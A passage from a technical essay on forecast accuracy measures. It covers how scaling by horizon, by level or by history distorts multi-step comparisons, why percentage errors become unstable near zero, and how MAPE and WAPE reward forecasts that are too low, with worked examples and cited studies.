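$$D_h = \frac{1}{T-h}\sum_{t=h+1}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-h}|.$$

On a long random walk, $D_h$ grows with $\sqrt{h}$ as well, so the naive forecast scores about 1 at every horizon.

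To get a single figure, an evaluator can divide the overall MAE by the average of $D_1$ to $D_H$, which keeps the order of the methods. Dividing each horizon's MAE by its own $D_h$ reweights the horizons, just as dividing by separate levels does. On the random walk above, a unit of error at horizon 1 then counts 3.46 times as much as one at horizon 12.

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the procedure is complicated to implement and may make the result harder to interpret. They add that scores from different series are not comparable if the evaluator used a naive benchmark for one and a seasonal naive benchmark for another.

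When the history is short, $D_{12}$ is also based on much less information than $D_1$. Three years of monthly data contain 35 one-month changes but only 24 twelve-month changes, and neighbouring twelve-month changes share 11 of their 12 months.

The matched divisor can also make scores far too low or far too high. If sales rise by 10 units a month, $D_1$ is 10 and $D_{12}$ is 120, so a forecast that misses by 60 a year ahead scores 0.5, although any method that modelled the trend would have had almost no error. Seasonality has the opposite effect. Demand that alternates between 10 and 12 has a $D_1$ of 2 and a $D_2$ of 0, so the score at horizon 2 is undefined. In monthly data with a strong yearly pattern, $D_{12}$ can be much smaller than $D_6$, so the score may jump at horizon 12 even if the forecasts there are no worse.

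In *Prediction in Projection*, Garland and Bradley (2015) used two versions of one method to forecast simulated chaotic systems and measurements of a computer processor. They scored the forecasts at horizons of 1, 10, 50 and 100 steps with a horizon-matched measure called h-MASE, whose divisor is the root-mean-square error of a random-walk forecast, accumulated over the $h$ steps.

On the processor running a compiler, the simpler version had an h-MASE of 1.488 at one step, 0.403 at ten and 0.101 at a hundred. The scores fall because the random walk gets worse faster than the method does, so they don't show that the distant forecasts were more accurate. In plots of 50-step forecasts for one of the chaotic systems, the forecasts left the true path after a while and returned only when new data arrived. Garland and Bradley warn readers to compare h-MASE only across methods at the same $h$, not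 across different values of $h$.

They also write that h-MASE is always lower than MASE, because the random walk's errors grow with the horizon. That is a safe assumption for many series, but not for the alternating series, whose two-step changes are smaller than its one-step changes.

The matched divisor suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a method beats the naive forecast at a given horizon. A planner deciding how far ahead to commit needs to know how quickly the errors grow, which the matched divisor obscures. The MAE shows this growth in original units, or when divided by the same number at every horizon.

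### Trends and level shifts inside the test window

WAPE scales all errors by one level computed from the whole test window, so a change of level late in the window changes the weight of earlier errors. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate this with two series that have the same observed value and forecast at one point. The level of one series drops later in the window, so the same error counts for more in that series.

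Suppose one product sells 100 units a month for six months, while another sells 100 a month for three months and then 40 a month for three. The forecaster misses by 10 units in month 2 for both products and is exactly right in every other month. The WAPE is 1.7% (10/600) for the steady product and 2.4% (10/420) for the one whose sales dropped. Level scaling is meant to give more weight to errors on smaller series, but both products sold 100 units in month 2. The error gets more weight for the second product only because its sales fell in later months, which the forecaster predicted exactly.

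Hewamalage and colleagues describe the same effect for trends. When a series rises strongly, its later values enlarge the divisor, so an error of a given size counts for less than it would without the trend. A downward trend makes the error count for more.

A shift inside the test window doesn't affect in-sample scaling, because the divisor is calculated from earlier data. An older shift distorts it, much as a trend in the history does. In another example from Hewamalage and colleagues, two series have identical test windows and identical forecasts, but one has a break in its history and gets a slightly higher sMAE. In an invented example, two products each sell about 100 a month now, and their forecasts miss by 5 on average. If one has sold 100 a month for three years, its sMAE is 5%. If the other sold 60 a month for two years and 100 in the third, its in-sample mean is 73.3 and its sMAE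 is 6.8%.

These distortions can change rankings only in averages over several series, because two methods on the same series and window share a divisor. For series with trends, Hewamalage and colleagues suggest computing the level over a rolling window, with a width that suits the data. The level then follows the trend, but errors in the same test window get different divisors, so scaling can again reverse the ranking of two methods on a single series.

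A level shift also makes errors grow with the horizon when forecasts come from many origins. Suppose monthly sales are 100 through month 18 and 50 from then on, and a planner makes naive forecasts from each of months 1 to 24. At horizon 1, only the forecast from month 18 is wrong. At horizon 12, the forecasts from months 7 to 18 are all wrong, because each was made before the drop for a month after it. The MAE is 2.1 at horizon 1 and 25 at horizon 12, so a single drop makes the longer horizon look 12 times as hard to forecast. Dividing each MAE by the mean sales in its own target months widens the gap. That mean is 85.4 at horizon 1 but 62.5 at horizon 12, where more of the target months come after the drop, so the scaled errors are 2.4% and 40%.

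### Levels, changes and totals

Even without scaling, the result of a multi-step comparison can depend on whether the evaluator scores levels or changes. Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, pointed out that rewriting a linear model in changes instead of levels leaves the model the same but alters its mean squared forecast error. One method can therefore win on levels and lose on changes.

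This cannot happen at horizon 1, because the forecaster knows the last observed value, so an error of 4 in next month's level is also an error of 4 in next month's change. From horizon 2 on, the forecast change is the difference between two forecasts. Its error at horizon 2 is $e_{T+2}-e_{T+1}$, so the size of that error depends on how similar the successive level errors are.

| | Errors in levels | MSE, levels | Errors in changes | MSE, changes | Error in two-month total |
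|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4, 4 | 16 | 4, 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Method B | 3, −3 | 9 | 3, −6 | 22.5 | 0 |

Method B forecasts the levels better, and method A forecasts the changes better. The ranking by MAE also reverses, with 4 for A and 3 for B in levels but 2 for A and 4.5 for B in changes. A buyer who orders two months' stock at once needs only the total, which method B forecasts exactly. Dividing by a common level doesn't help choose between the methods, because it leaves their order within each column unchanged.

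Clements and Hendry examined a criterion that gives the same ranking in every such representation, the generalised forecast error second moment. It is the determinant of the matrix of average squares and cross-products of the errors at all horizons. With two horizons and averages $E$ over many origins, it equals

$$E(e_1^2)\,E(e_2^2) - \left[E(e_1e_2)\right]^2.$$

Replacing $e_2$ by $e_2-e_1$ leaves the value unchanged, so evaluating levels and evaluating changes always give the same result. However, the criterion can give a perfect score to a poor forecast. A method that misses by exactly 4 at both horizons from every origin gets $16\times16-16^2=0$.

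Fildes objected in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* that choosing a measure for its invariance ignores other important criteria. The objection is convincing for most users, because a buyer or a budget officer already knows whether the decision depends on levels, changes or totals. The evaluator can score that quantity directly, as long as they choose it before seeing the results.

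### What to show for each horizon

Any single summary figure depends on how the horizons are weighted, so a report on multi-step forecasts should include a table with a row for each horizon, or for a few representative ones. Suppose the ice-cream maker has made forecasts at the end of March each year for ten years and compares the results with a benchmark that repeats the previous year's figure. Sales average 100 crates a month over the whole year.

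| Horizon | Forecasts | Mean sales | MAE, benchmark | MAE, maker | MAE / own level | MAE / yearly level | Maker / benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (April) | 10 | 50 | 8 | 5 | 10% | 5% | 0.63 |
| 4 (July) | 10 | 200 | 20 | 10 | 5% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 7 (October) | 10 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 30% | 12% | 1.20 |

The errors grow steadily in crates and as a share of the yearly level, but July has the lowest error as a share of its own level. The last column shows that in October, repeating last year's figure would have been more accurate than the forecast. Readers can calculate the other columns from the MAEs and mean sales, or choose a different divisor. Because every forecast starts in March, separating the effect of the forecast horizon from the effect of the season would also require forecasts that start in other months.

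The number of forecasts should have its own column because it often falls as the horizon lengthens. *Forecasting unstable processes* fitted models to the first 100 observations of each economic series, forecast 1 to 20 steps ahead, then added one observation and repeated the process to the end of the data. For most series this gave 40 one-step forecasts but only 20 twenty-step forecasts, and consecutive twenty-step forecasts cover almost the same stretch of time. The forecast origins also differ between horizons, so part of any gap between the horizons may reflect the periods each one covered. Restricting every horizon to the origins that have a complete test window removes that problem but discards some short-horizon forecasts.

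An average over horizons can hide large differences between them. In the same study, modelling changes instead of levels improved accuracy for one series by about 5% one step ahead and by more than 30% twenty steps ahead.

*Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* (2020) reports forecasts 12 steps ahead in a separate table, which covers ten variables, including industrial production, employment and the unemployment rate. The top row gives a benchmark's RMSE in original units, and most of the rows below give another method's RMSE as a ratio to it. For industrial production, the benchmark's RMSE is 0.003 and an autoregressive model's ratio is 0.97. A reader can recover the original errors by multiplying, but only if the benchmark's RMSE is printed with enough digits. A printed 0.003 could be anything from 0.0025 to 0.0035, a far wider range than the 3% difference between the two methods.

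In *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, Catt (2026) tested whether a statistic computed from the history alone could indicate which series would be easy to forecast at each of 18 horizons, using 47,992 monthly series from the M4 competition. The statistic was auto-mutual information (AMI), which measures how much knowing a value reduces uncertainty about the value $h$ steps later. At each horizon, he sorted the series into ten equal groups by AMI and calculated each group's median MASE, so he compared only forecasts at the same horizon. Averaged over the horizons, the median was 29% lower in the highest-AMI group than in the lowest for exponential smoothing, and 37% lower for a neural network called N-BEATS.

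The seasonal naive forecast showed the opposite pattern, with a median MASE that rose from 0.84 in the lowest group to 1.24 in the highest. Catt attributes this to the divisor, which at every horizon is the in-sample error of the seasonal naive method itself. Strongly seasonal series tend to have high AMI and a small divisor, so their scores can be high even when their unscaled errors are low. As a check, he scored the ordinary naive forecast with the same divisor, and the reversal disappeared. A column of unscaled errors would let readers spot such an effect, but with thousands of series, the column would need to list each series separately or group those of similar size.

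Each series in the study had only one origin, so every MASE at a given horizon was based on a single error. Catt describes these individual scores as extremely noisy, and the rank correlation between AMI and accuracy across series was only 0.11 for exponential smoothing and 0.13 for N-BEATS. The group medians are much steadier because each one summarises about 4,800 series. For an evaluator with one series and one origin, a row of that table would hold a single error instead of a group median.

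Evaluating each horizon separately also showed where AMI was useful. On average over the 18 months, it predicted accuracy slightly better than ordinary autocorrelation did. But the advantage appeared only from month 4 for exponential smoothing and from month 5 for N-BEATS, so it would not have helped a planner who orders stock two months ahead.

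## Why the ratio becomes unstable near zero

A level-scaled error is a fraction, so its behaviour near zero depends on whether the error shrinks as fast as the level. It also depends on whether the divisor itself can reach zero. There are four cases:

- The errors shrink in proportion to the level. A forecaster who is always 4% too low misses by 4 units at a level of 100 and by 0.04 units at a level of 1. The ratio is 4% both times.
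- The errors stop shrinking at some minimum size, a noise floor, while the level keeps falling. The ratio then grows without limit.
- The series takes both signs and the evaluator divides by its signed mean. Positive and negative values cancel, so the divisor can be tiny although most of the values are large.
- Every value in the test window is zero. A level taken from that window is then zero too, and the ratio is infinite if the forecast was wrong anywhere and undefined (0/0) if it was right throughout.

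### When the errors stop shrinking

Suppose a wholesaler runs down a discontinued product over five months, and the forecast misses by 2 tonnes every month.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, tonnes | 100 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Error, tonnes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Error / sales | 2% | 4% | 20% | 100% | 400% |
| Share of the MAPE | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.8% | 19.0% | 76.0% |

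The MAPE is 105%, and month 5 accounts for 76% of it. The WAPE is 10/162.5, or 6.2%. Cutting the error in month 5 by one tonne would lower the MAPE by 40 percentage points, while cutting four tonnes of error, one from each of the other months, would lower it by less than 13 points.

WAPE is low here only because the window includes the busy months. Over months 4 and 5 alone, it is 160%. If the wholesaler sold 200 tonnes a month before the decline, sMAE is 1%, which is stable but outdated.

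Many series have both a floor and a proportional part. If the MAE is roughly $a + bL$ at level $L$, then

$$\frac{\text{MAE}}{L} = b + \frac{a}{L}.$$

With a floor of $a = 2$ and a proportional part of $b = 5\%$, the two contribute equally to the MAE when the level is 40. The ratio mostly reflects proportional accuracy well above that level, but well below it, mostly how small the series has become. An evaluator can look for a floor by plotting the MAE against the level and checking whether the MAE approaches zero or a positive value as the level approaches zero.

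Electricity prices show how large the effect can be. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) compares four neural networks and four versions of a linear regression on five markets. German prices were sometimes negative or very close to zero. The table gives the range across the eight models for three of the markets.

| Market | MAE, euros per megawatt-hour | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | 1.7–2.0 | 5–6% |
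| France | 4.1–4.7 | 15–19% |
| Germany | 3.6–4.3 | 83–133% |

All eight models had a lower MAE in Germany than in France, but their MAPE was five to eight times as high in Germany. In both France and Belgium, choosing the model with the lowest MAPE would have meant choosing the one ranked sixth of eight by MAE. *Bridging an energy system model with an ensemble deep-learning approach* (2024) avoids MAPE for day-ahead prices because its sample also contains zero and near-zero prices.

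Demand for grid electricity can also fall almost to zero where rooftop solar panels cover most of a region's needs at midday. According to the Australian Energy Market Operator's *2023 South Australian Electricity Report*, the state used 11,506 gigawatt-hours of grid electricity in 2022–23, an average of about 1,300 megawatts. On 1 October 2023, demand on the grid fell to 3 megawatts. A forecast error of 30 megawatts is 2.3% of the average but 1,000% of that minimum.

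Ratios can also mislead, though less severely, when the level is well above zero. In AEMO's *2024 Forecast Accuracy Report* (2024), the forecast of extra consumption from new connections was 22.7% too high, or 129 gigawatt-hours, while the forecast for large industrial sites was 4.8% too high, or 2,093 gigawatt-hours. Someone who used the percentages to decide what to fix would start with the new connections, even though that error changed the total by only 0.1%.

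Epidemic forecasts can also have this problem, because case counts often drop to low levels in the closing phase. *Spatio-temporal epidemic forecasting with graph-based transformer* notes this when it rejects MAPE. A model that tracks the peak well but overestimates the last few cases can have a very high MAPE.

### The best possible forecast of a small count

As the level approaches zero, the ratio grows more slowly for counts than for a series with a fixed error floor, because count errors also shrink, though more slowly than the level. The standard model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of independent events in a period, such as purchases by many customers who each have a small chance of buying. Its mean and variance both equal its rate $\lambda$.

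Give the forecaster every advantage and suppose that she knows $\lambda$ exactly. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, so her RMSE is the standard deviation, $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Relative to the level,

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\lambda} = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

For a Poisson count with mean $\lambda$, forecasting the median gives the lowest expected absolute error. The chance of a zero is $e^{-\lambda}$, which is above one half when $\lambda$ is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the median is then zero. The absolute error of a zero forecast is the count itself, whose mean is $\lambda$, so MAE/$\lambda$ is exactly 1.

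| Rate $\lambda$ | RMSE / $\lambda$, forecasting the mean | Median | MAE / $\lambda$, forecasting the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 32% | 10 | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 141% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 316% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1,000% | 0 | 100% |

No forecaster can do better without knowing which customers will buy. The divisor is the true rate, so none of the growth comes from a denominator that is low by chance. The MAE column stops at 100% only because forecasting zero becomes the best choice. From that point, the value is the same for a product that sells every other day and one that sells three or four times a year.

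Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, show how easily this effect can be mistaken for a difference in forecast quality. They took four weeks of sales from the M5 competition, a retail forecasting contest, and assigned each observed sale a rate that could have produced it under a Poisson distribution. This gave them an artificial "forecast" of equal quality in every department, for which they then computed the usual measures.

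| Department | Mean sales | MAE | WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.90 | 37% |
| Household 1 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 50% |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 77% |

When Tichy and colleagues compared only forecasts of about the same size, the departments performed equally well. They grouped the forecasts by predicted value, because grouping by observed value would select cases with hindsight. A manager who looks at WAPE would therefore waste the analysts' time on Hobbies, and one who looks at MAE would waste it on Foods.

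Real demand is usually noisier than Poisson. At the British supermarket Sainsbury's, 87.5% of items sell singly and 9.8% in pairs, and the multiple purchases add some variance. A DIY shop may sell no bathroom tiles for weeks, then enough for a whole bathroom. The percentages in the Poisson table are therefore closer to a minimum than to a target.

A small level can also hide real differences between forecasts. Tichy and colleagues call a forecast perfect if the outcomes around a prediction of 10 have a variance of 10, and unacceptable if the variance is 136. The corresponding RMSEs are 32% and 117% of the level. In one pattern they consider, the variance in excess of Poisson is proportional to the square of the rate, as it is when the forecaster's percentage uncertainty about the rate stays constant. At a rate of 0.1, the same two grades of forecast then have RMSEs of 316% and 336% of the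 level, because most of the error is Poisson noise that the forecaster can't reduce.

### Why the average may not exist

In practice nobody knows the true rate, so the evaluator divides by observed values, which are random. This randomness can also make the expected ratio infinite, even if the series never equals exactly zero.

Suppose that small observed values are about equally likely wherever they fall, so that the density of $|y|$ near zero is at least some positive number $g$. Suppose also that the forecast error there is at least $e_0 > 0$. For any small cut-off $\delta$ below some value $a$,

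$$E\left(\frac{|e|}{|y|}\right) \;\ge\; \int_{\delta}^{a} \frac{e_0\,g}{x}\,dx \;=\; e_0\,g\,\ln\frac{a}{\delta},$$

and the right-hand side grows without limit as $\delta$ goes to zero. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 are a tenth as likely as values between 0.1 and 1, but the ratios they produce are ten times as large. Each further step towards zero therefore adds the same amount to the expected ratio, and there is no last step.

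*Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact condition for the expected percentage error to be finite. For any forecast other than zero, $1/|y|$ must have a finite mean. That mean is infinite if the chance that $|y|$ is below a small $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$, but finite if the chance is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. In the paper's example, where outcomes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, every constant forecast has an infinite expected MAPE except a forecast of zero, which scores 100%.

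The problem is easy to miss because any sample of non-zero values has a finite MAPE. However, the average does not converge, even as more data is collected. With errors of 1 and observed values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical average ratio rises by about 2.3 each time the sample grows tenfold, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a value extremely close to zero.

Rounding keeps the divisor from becoming arbitrarily small, but it also makes the score depend on the rounding. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) describes an analyst who forecast earnings of $1.63 per share for the chemical company Olin, which then lost one cent per share. The relative error was 164, or 16,400%. It would have been about 327 with an unrounded loss of half a cent, and about 110 with a loss of a cent and a half. The forecast was bad in all three cases, but no investor would care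 about the difference between the scores. For one of its calculations, the study kept only the lowest 90% of errors.

Dropping extreme values creates other problems. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) examined 6,882 monthly forecasts from a European maker of household and personal-care products, where only 4% of the demands were zero. Excluding every month with demand below 10 units, as an earlier study had done, did not fix the percentage errors, because in many of the remaining months the error was still larger than the demand. Percentage errors become unstable when the level of the series is small relative to the error, so a cut-off in units can't reliably identify the months that cause the problem. Trimming a fixed share of the largest percentage errors also shifts the average of a skewed distribution, by an amount that depends on the share and the sample size.

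In Davydenko and Fildes's data, managers had adjusted 69% of the company's statistical forecasts by hand. The adjustments improved accuracy as measured by the median percentage error but worsened it as measured by the trimmed MAPE. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* also uses medians, because a few series contained very large percentage errors. A median is stable, but it doesn't reflect how large the errors are in the worse half of the forecasts, so Davydenko and Fildes don't regard it as a sufficient replacement.

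Significance tests also break down. The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference between two methods' losses by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. This comparison relies on the central limit theorem, which requires the losses to have a finite mean and variance. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, simulated a series centred on zero and 1,000 forecasts from each of two equally accurate models, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. The test statistic followed the normal distribution with squared or absolute errors. With percentage errors its distribution was far from normal, so the usual significance levels were not valid. Dividing all the errors by one fixed number does not change the test result, which is Franses' argument for MASE and applies equally to the sMAE of a single series from a single origin.

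### What pooling does

WAPE divides by a sum, and a sum of absolute values is small only if every one of them is small. If each of $n$ independent absolute values has a density of about $g$ near zero, the chance that their sum $S$ falls below a small $\varepsilon$ is about

$$P(S < \varepsilon) \approx \frac{(g\varepsilon)^n}{n!}.$$

The density of the sum near zero is therefore proportional to $s^{n-1}$. The mean of $1/S$ depends on the integral of $s^{n-2}$ near zero, which is finite when $n \ge 2$. The variance of $1/S$ depends on the integral of $s^{n-3}$, which is finite when $n \ge 3$. So if the errors are well behaved, the expected WAPE exists with at least two values, and an average of many WAPEs has a meaningful standard error with at least three.

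A finite mean can still be a distorted one. By how much does a varying divisor raise the average ratio? Write $D$ for the divisor, $\mu$ for its mean and $c$ for its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Expanding $1/D$ around $\mu$ gives

$$E\left(\frac{1}{D}\right) \approx \frac{1}{\mu}\left(1 + c^2\right).$$

If the errors are unrelated to the divisor, the average ratio is therefore about $1 + c^2$ times the ratio of the averages. A divisor that varies by 20% ($c = 0.2$) raises the average ratio by about 4%. The next table shows how accurate this approximation is when the divisor is the sum of $n$ independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, for which $c^2 = 1/(3n)$.

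| Values in the sum | True inflation | $1 + c^2$ | Variance of $1/S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 1.33 | infinite |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.17 | infinite |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.11 | finite |
| 12 | 1.03 | 1.03 | finite |

The approximation works for twelve values but is badly wrong for one or two. It gives a modest, plausible figure when the true answer is infinite, so it is reliable only when $c$ is small and the divisor has practically no chance of coming near zero. It also fails when errors rise and fall with the level. If every error is 10% of the level, the ratio is always 10% and there is no inflation.

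For Poisson sales, the variance of the total equals its mean, so $c^2$ is one divided by the expected total. The inflation is about 1% for a window with 100 expected sales and about 4% for one with 25, however many months the window covers. At 0.3 sales a month, a four-month window has 1.2 expected sales. The formula gives an inflation of 83%, but the true average is infinite because there is a 30% chance that total sales are zero.

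Pooling also protects less when the values in the window rise and fall together. In the last weeks of an epidemic, for example, all the counts are low at once, so summing four of them is not much safer than using one.

### Positive and negative values that cancel

A longer window does not protect a signed mean from falling near zero as it does a mean of absolute values. Absolute values must all be small for their mean to be small, but large signed values can cancel. The mean of $n$ independent normal values is also normal, so its density at zero is positive for every $n$. Unless the error also approaches zero when this mean does, the expected ratio is infinite for any window length.

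The instability matters little for a series well away from zero. Suppose monthly net sales average 50 with a standard deviation of 100. Over 36 months, the standard error of the mean is 16.7, so zero is three standard errors away and the sample mean will almost never get close to it. Over four months, the standard error is 50, and the sample mean has a 16% chance of being negative.

A negative divisor reverses the ranking of forecasts. If the in-sample mean is −2, a forecast with an MAE of 10 has an sMAE of −5 and one with an MAE of 20 has an sMAE of −10. Software that picks the lowest score will choose the worse forecast.

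When the true mean of a series is zero, a longer history typically makes the sMAE larger. The sample mean it divides by shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the forecast errors stay the same size, so a history 16 times as long typically makes the sMAE about four times as large. Dividing by the mean absolute value would avoid this, because that settles at a positive value as the history grows. Share returns are close to the zero-mean case. Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* includes monthly returns on Disney shares, which contain negative values and exact zeros, as one of its three example series.

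Electricity demand can now change sign. A notice from the grid operator, reproduced in WattClarity's *New lowest points for ‘Market Demand’ in both VIC and SA*, forecast demand of −237 megawatts in South Australia for the early afternoon of 25 December 2025, meaning that small generators, mostly on rooftops, would produce more than the state consumed. Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* reports a state record of 112 hours of negative demand. The signed mean can be tiny over an afternoon when demand crosses zero, as it can for net sales after heavy returns, so the mean absolute value is the safer divisor.

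### Windows with nothing in them

The discussion of pooling so far assumed that exact zeros have probability zero, but in an intermittent series they have positive probability. If 70% of months have no sales and the months are independent, the chance that a window of $H$ months has no sales at all is $0.7^H$, which is 24% for four months and 1.4% for twelve. An evaluator with 1,000 such products and a four-month window should expect about 240 undefined or infinite WAPEs. Hewamalage and colleagues call this "not that rare" for short horizons and very intermittent series, which seems to understate how often it happens.

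Assuming that months are independent can understate the chance of an empty window. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) cites evidence that industrial demand often comes in streaks, with longer runs of zeros than chance would produce. If 70% of months are still empty overall, but an empty month follows another empty month 85% of the time, the chance of an empty window rises to $0.7 \times 0.85^3 = 43\%$ for four months and to 12% for twelve. Some of the industrial series alternated between zero and non-zero demand more often than chance would produce, which makes empty windows less common than they would be under independence.

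Windows with very few sales also make the ratio unstable. Suppose each sale is a single unit and the forecaster correctly predicts the mean, 0.3 units, for each of four independent months.

| Months with a sale | Probability | Total absolute error | WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 1.2 | infinite |
| 1 | 41.2% | 1.6 | 160% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 2.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.4 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.8 | 70% |

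The WAPE falls as the total error rises. The forecast's error in units is smallest when nothing sells, yet the WAPE is then infinite. A forecast of 50 units a month would also have an infinite WAPE, so the WAPE can't distinguish a nearly perfect forecast from an absurd one in a window with no sales.

Many evaluators leave such windows out. In this example, the average WAPE of the remaining windows is 130%, while total error divided by total sales over a large number of products is 140%. The omission lowers the score because it removes the windows in which every forecast was too high. It would lower the score even more for a method that over-forecasts dying products.

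Scaling by a level from the history is safer. If each month independently has a 70% chance of being zero, 36 months are almost never all zero, but a product launched three months ago has a 34% chance of having only zeros. Pooling the whole dataset, as ND does, practically rules out a zero divisor, although it lets the large series dominate. Evaluators can also add a floor to the denominator, but Kazemzadeh and Naderi object to using an arbitrary constant without disclosing it. They ask evaluators instead to state which series and periods had an undefined denominator. When 240 of 1,000 products are affected, that information may matter more to a reader than the average over the other 760.

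## Which forecasts a level-scaled error rewards

Analysts tune models to an error measure, and managers pick methods that score well on it, so the measure affects what people forecast. When the divisor is an outcome unknown at the forecast origin, a forecaster can usually improve the expected score by forecasting too low. Dividing by the history removes that incentive, but a forecast of zero still has the lowest MAE when most observations are zero.

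### Dividing by an outcome nobody knew

Davydenko and Fildes repeat an example from Kolassa and Schütz, in which a series takes values spread evenly between 10 and 50. The median and mean are both 30, so a forecast of 30 minimises both the expected absolute error and the expected squared error, but a forecast of 22 has a lower MAPE.

The median minimises the MAE because small changes in the forecast $f$ affect all outcomes equally. MAPE divides each change in the error by the outcome $y$, so an outcome of 10 counts five times as much as an outcome of 50. The best forecast is the point where the weights on the two sides balance:

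$$\int_{10}^{f}\frac{dy}{y} = \int_{f}^{50}\frac{dy}{y} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln\frac{f}{10} = \ln\frac{50}{f} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \sqrt{500} \approx 22.4.$$

Lowering the forecast from 30 to 22.4 cuts the expected MAPE from 44% to 38%, but it raises the expected MAE from 10 to 11.5 and makes the forecasts 7.6 units too low on average.

Gneiting gives the general result. If the outcome has density $p(y)$, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute percentage error is the median of a different distribution, whose density is proportional to $p(y)/y$. The same reasoning works for any error $S(f,y)$ and any weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, because

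$$E\left[w(Y)\,S(f,Y)\right] = \int S(f,y)\,w(y)\,p(y)\,dy.$$

Minimising this is the same as minimising the unweighted error for a density proportional to $w(y)\,p(y)$. Squared percentage errors have the weight $1/y^2$, which emphasises low outcomes even more, so the optimal forecast is the mean of a distribution shifted further towards low values. For values spread evenly from 10 to 50, this forecast is 20.1.

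MAPE's bias towards low forecasts can be much larger on skewed data. Modern Forecasting reports a result from Stephan Kolassa that the mode minimises the MAPE for a log-normal distribution. The log-normal series described earlier has a mean of about 4.5 and a mode of about 0.8, so a model tuned to MAPE on such a series would forecast less than a fifth of average demand.

In Gneiting's simulation of asset values, no optimal forecast exists because values very close to zero are too common. The average absolute percentage error, expressed as a ratio, is 14,000 for the pessimist, who always forecasts 0.05, and 258,000 for the statistician, who knows the process. A forecast of 0.0000000001 beats both with a score of 1.00. Dividing by the forecast instead of the outcome rewards high forecasts instead. The optimist, who always forecasts 5, then beats the statistician, and the best forecast for the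 values between 10 and 50 rises to 36.

These effects matter because many people use percentage errors. In three business surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting collects, between 44% and 52% of respondents used them, more than used absolute or squared errors.

Davydenko and Fildes found the same bias in their data on managers' adjustments to statistical forecasts. Raising a forecast tends to help if demand turns out high and to hurt if it turns out low. MAPE divides the gains by large numbers and the losses by small ones, so it underrates upward adjustments. It overrates downward adjustments for the same reason.

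| | MAPE before | MAPE after | Average change in MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward adjustments | 39% | 62% | 4% lower |
| Downward adjustments | 70% | 45% | 29% lower |

The last column averages each product's MAE relative to that of the unadjusted forecast. By that measure, upward adjustments improved accuracy slightly, but by MAPE they made it much worse. Some of the gap comes from a few huge percentage errors. With the largest 2% trimmed, upward adjustments raise MAPE by only about 10 points, from 31% to 41%. A company that judged its planners by MAPE would still have told them to stop raising forecasts.

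### Uncertain windows and fixed divisors

WAPE weights all the errors in a test window equally, so individual months no longer bias the forecast downward. But averaging WAPEs over many windows weights the windows unequally.

Suppose that sales stay at 10 a month throughout a window or at 50 a month throughout it, with equal probability, and that the forecaster can't tell which. The mean is 30. If the evaluator divides each window's MSE by the square of that window's own level, the expected score for a flat forecast $f$ is

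$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(f-10)^2}{10^2} + \frac{(f-50)^2}{50^2}\right].$$

An error of a given size counts 25 times as much in a low window as in a high one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f = \frac{1/10 + 1/50}{1/10^2 + 1/50^2} = \frac{0.12}{0.0104} \approx 11.5.$$

The next table compares this forecast with two others. The last column divides by a historical mean of 30 instead.

| Flat forecast | Average WAPE | MSE / squared test level | MSE / squared in-sample mean |
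|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 11.5 | 46% | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 120% | 2.08 | 0.44 |

The forecast of 10 has the lowest average WAPE, so a forecaster judged by WAPE should always assume the low level. All three forecasts have an expected MAE of 20, so plain MAE creates no such incentive.

The bias is much smaller when the level is fairly predictable. Let $M$ be the mean of the test window, $\mu$ its expected value and $c$ its coefficient of variation. For an MSE divided by $M^2$, the best flat forecast is

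$$f = \frac{E(1/M)}{E(1/M^2)} \approx \mu\,(1-2c^2),$$

where the approximation requires a small $c$. If the window mean varies by 10%, the best forecast is about 2% too low. For Poisson sales, $c^2$ is one divided by the expected total, so a window with 100 expected sales also has a bias of about 2%, and one with 25 expected sales a bias of about 8%. A large retailer forecasting its total sales can ignore this. Someone forecasting single products in a small shop can't.

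An in-sample divisor has no such effect, because the forecaster knows it when making the forecast. Dividing every possible error by the same known number doesn't change which forecast has the lowest expected error. The median therefore still minimises expected sMAE, and the mean still minimises expected sMSE, as with MAE and MSE. Different products still get different weights in the overall average, which can change the ranking of two imperfect methods, but forecasters can't improve their expected score by forecasting lower than they believe.

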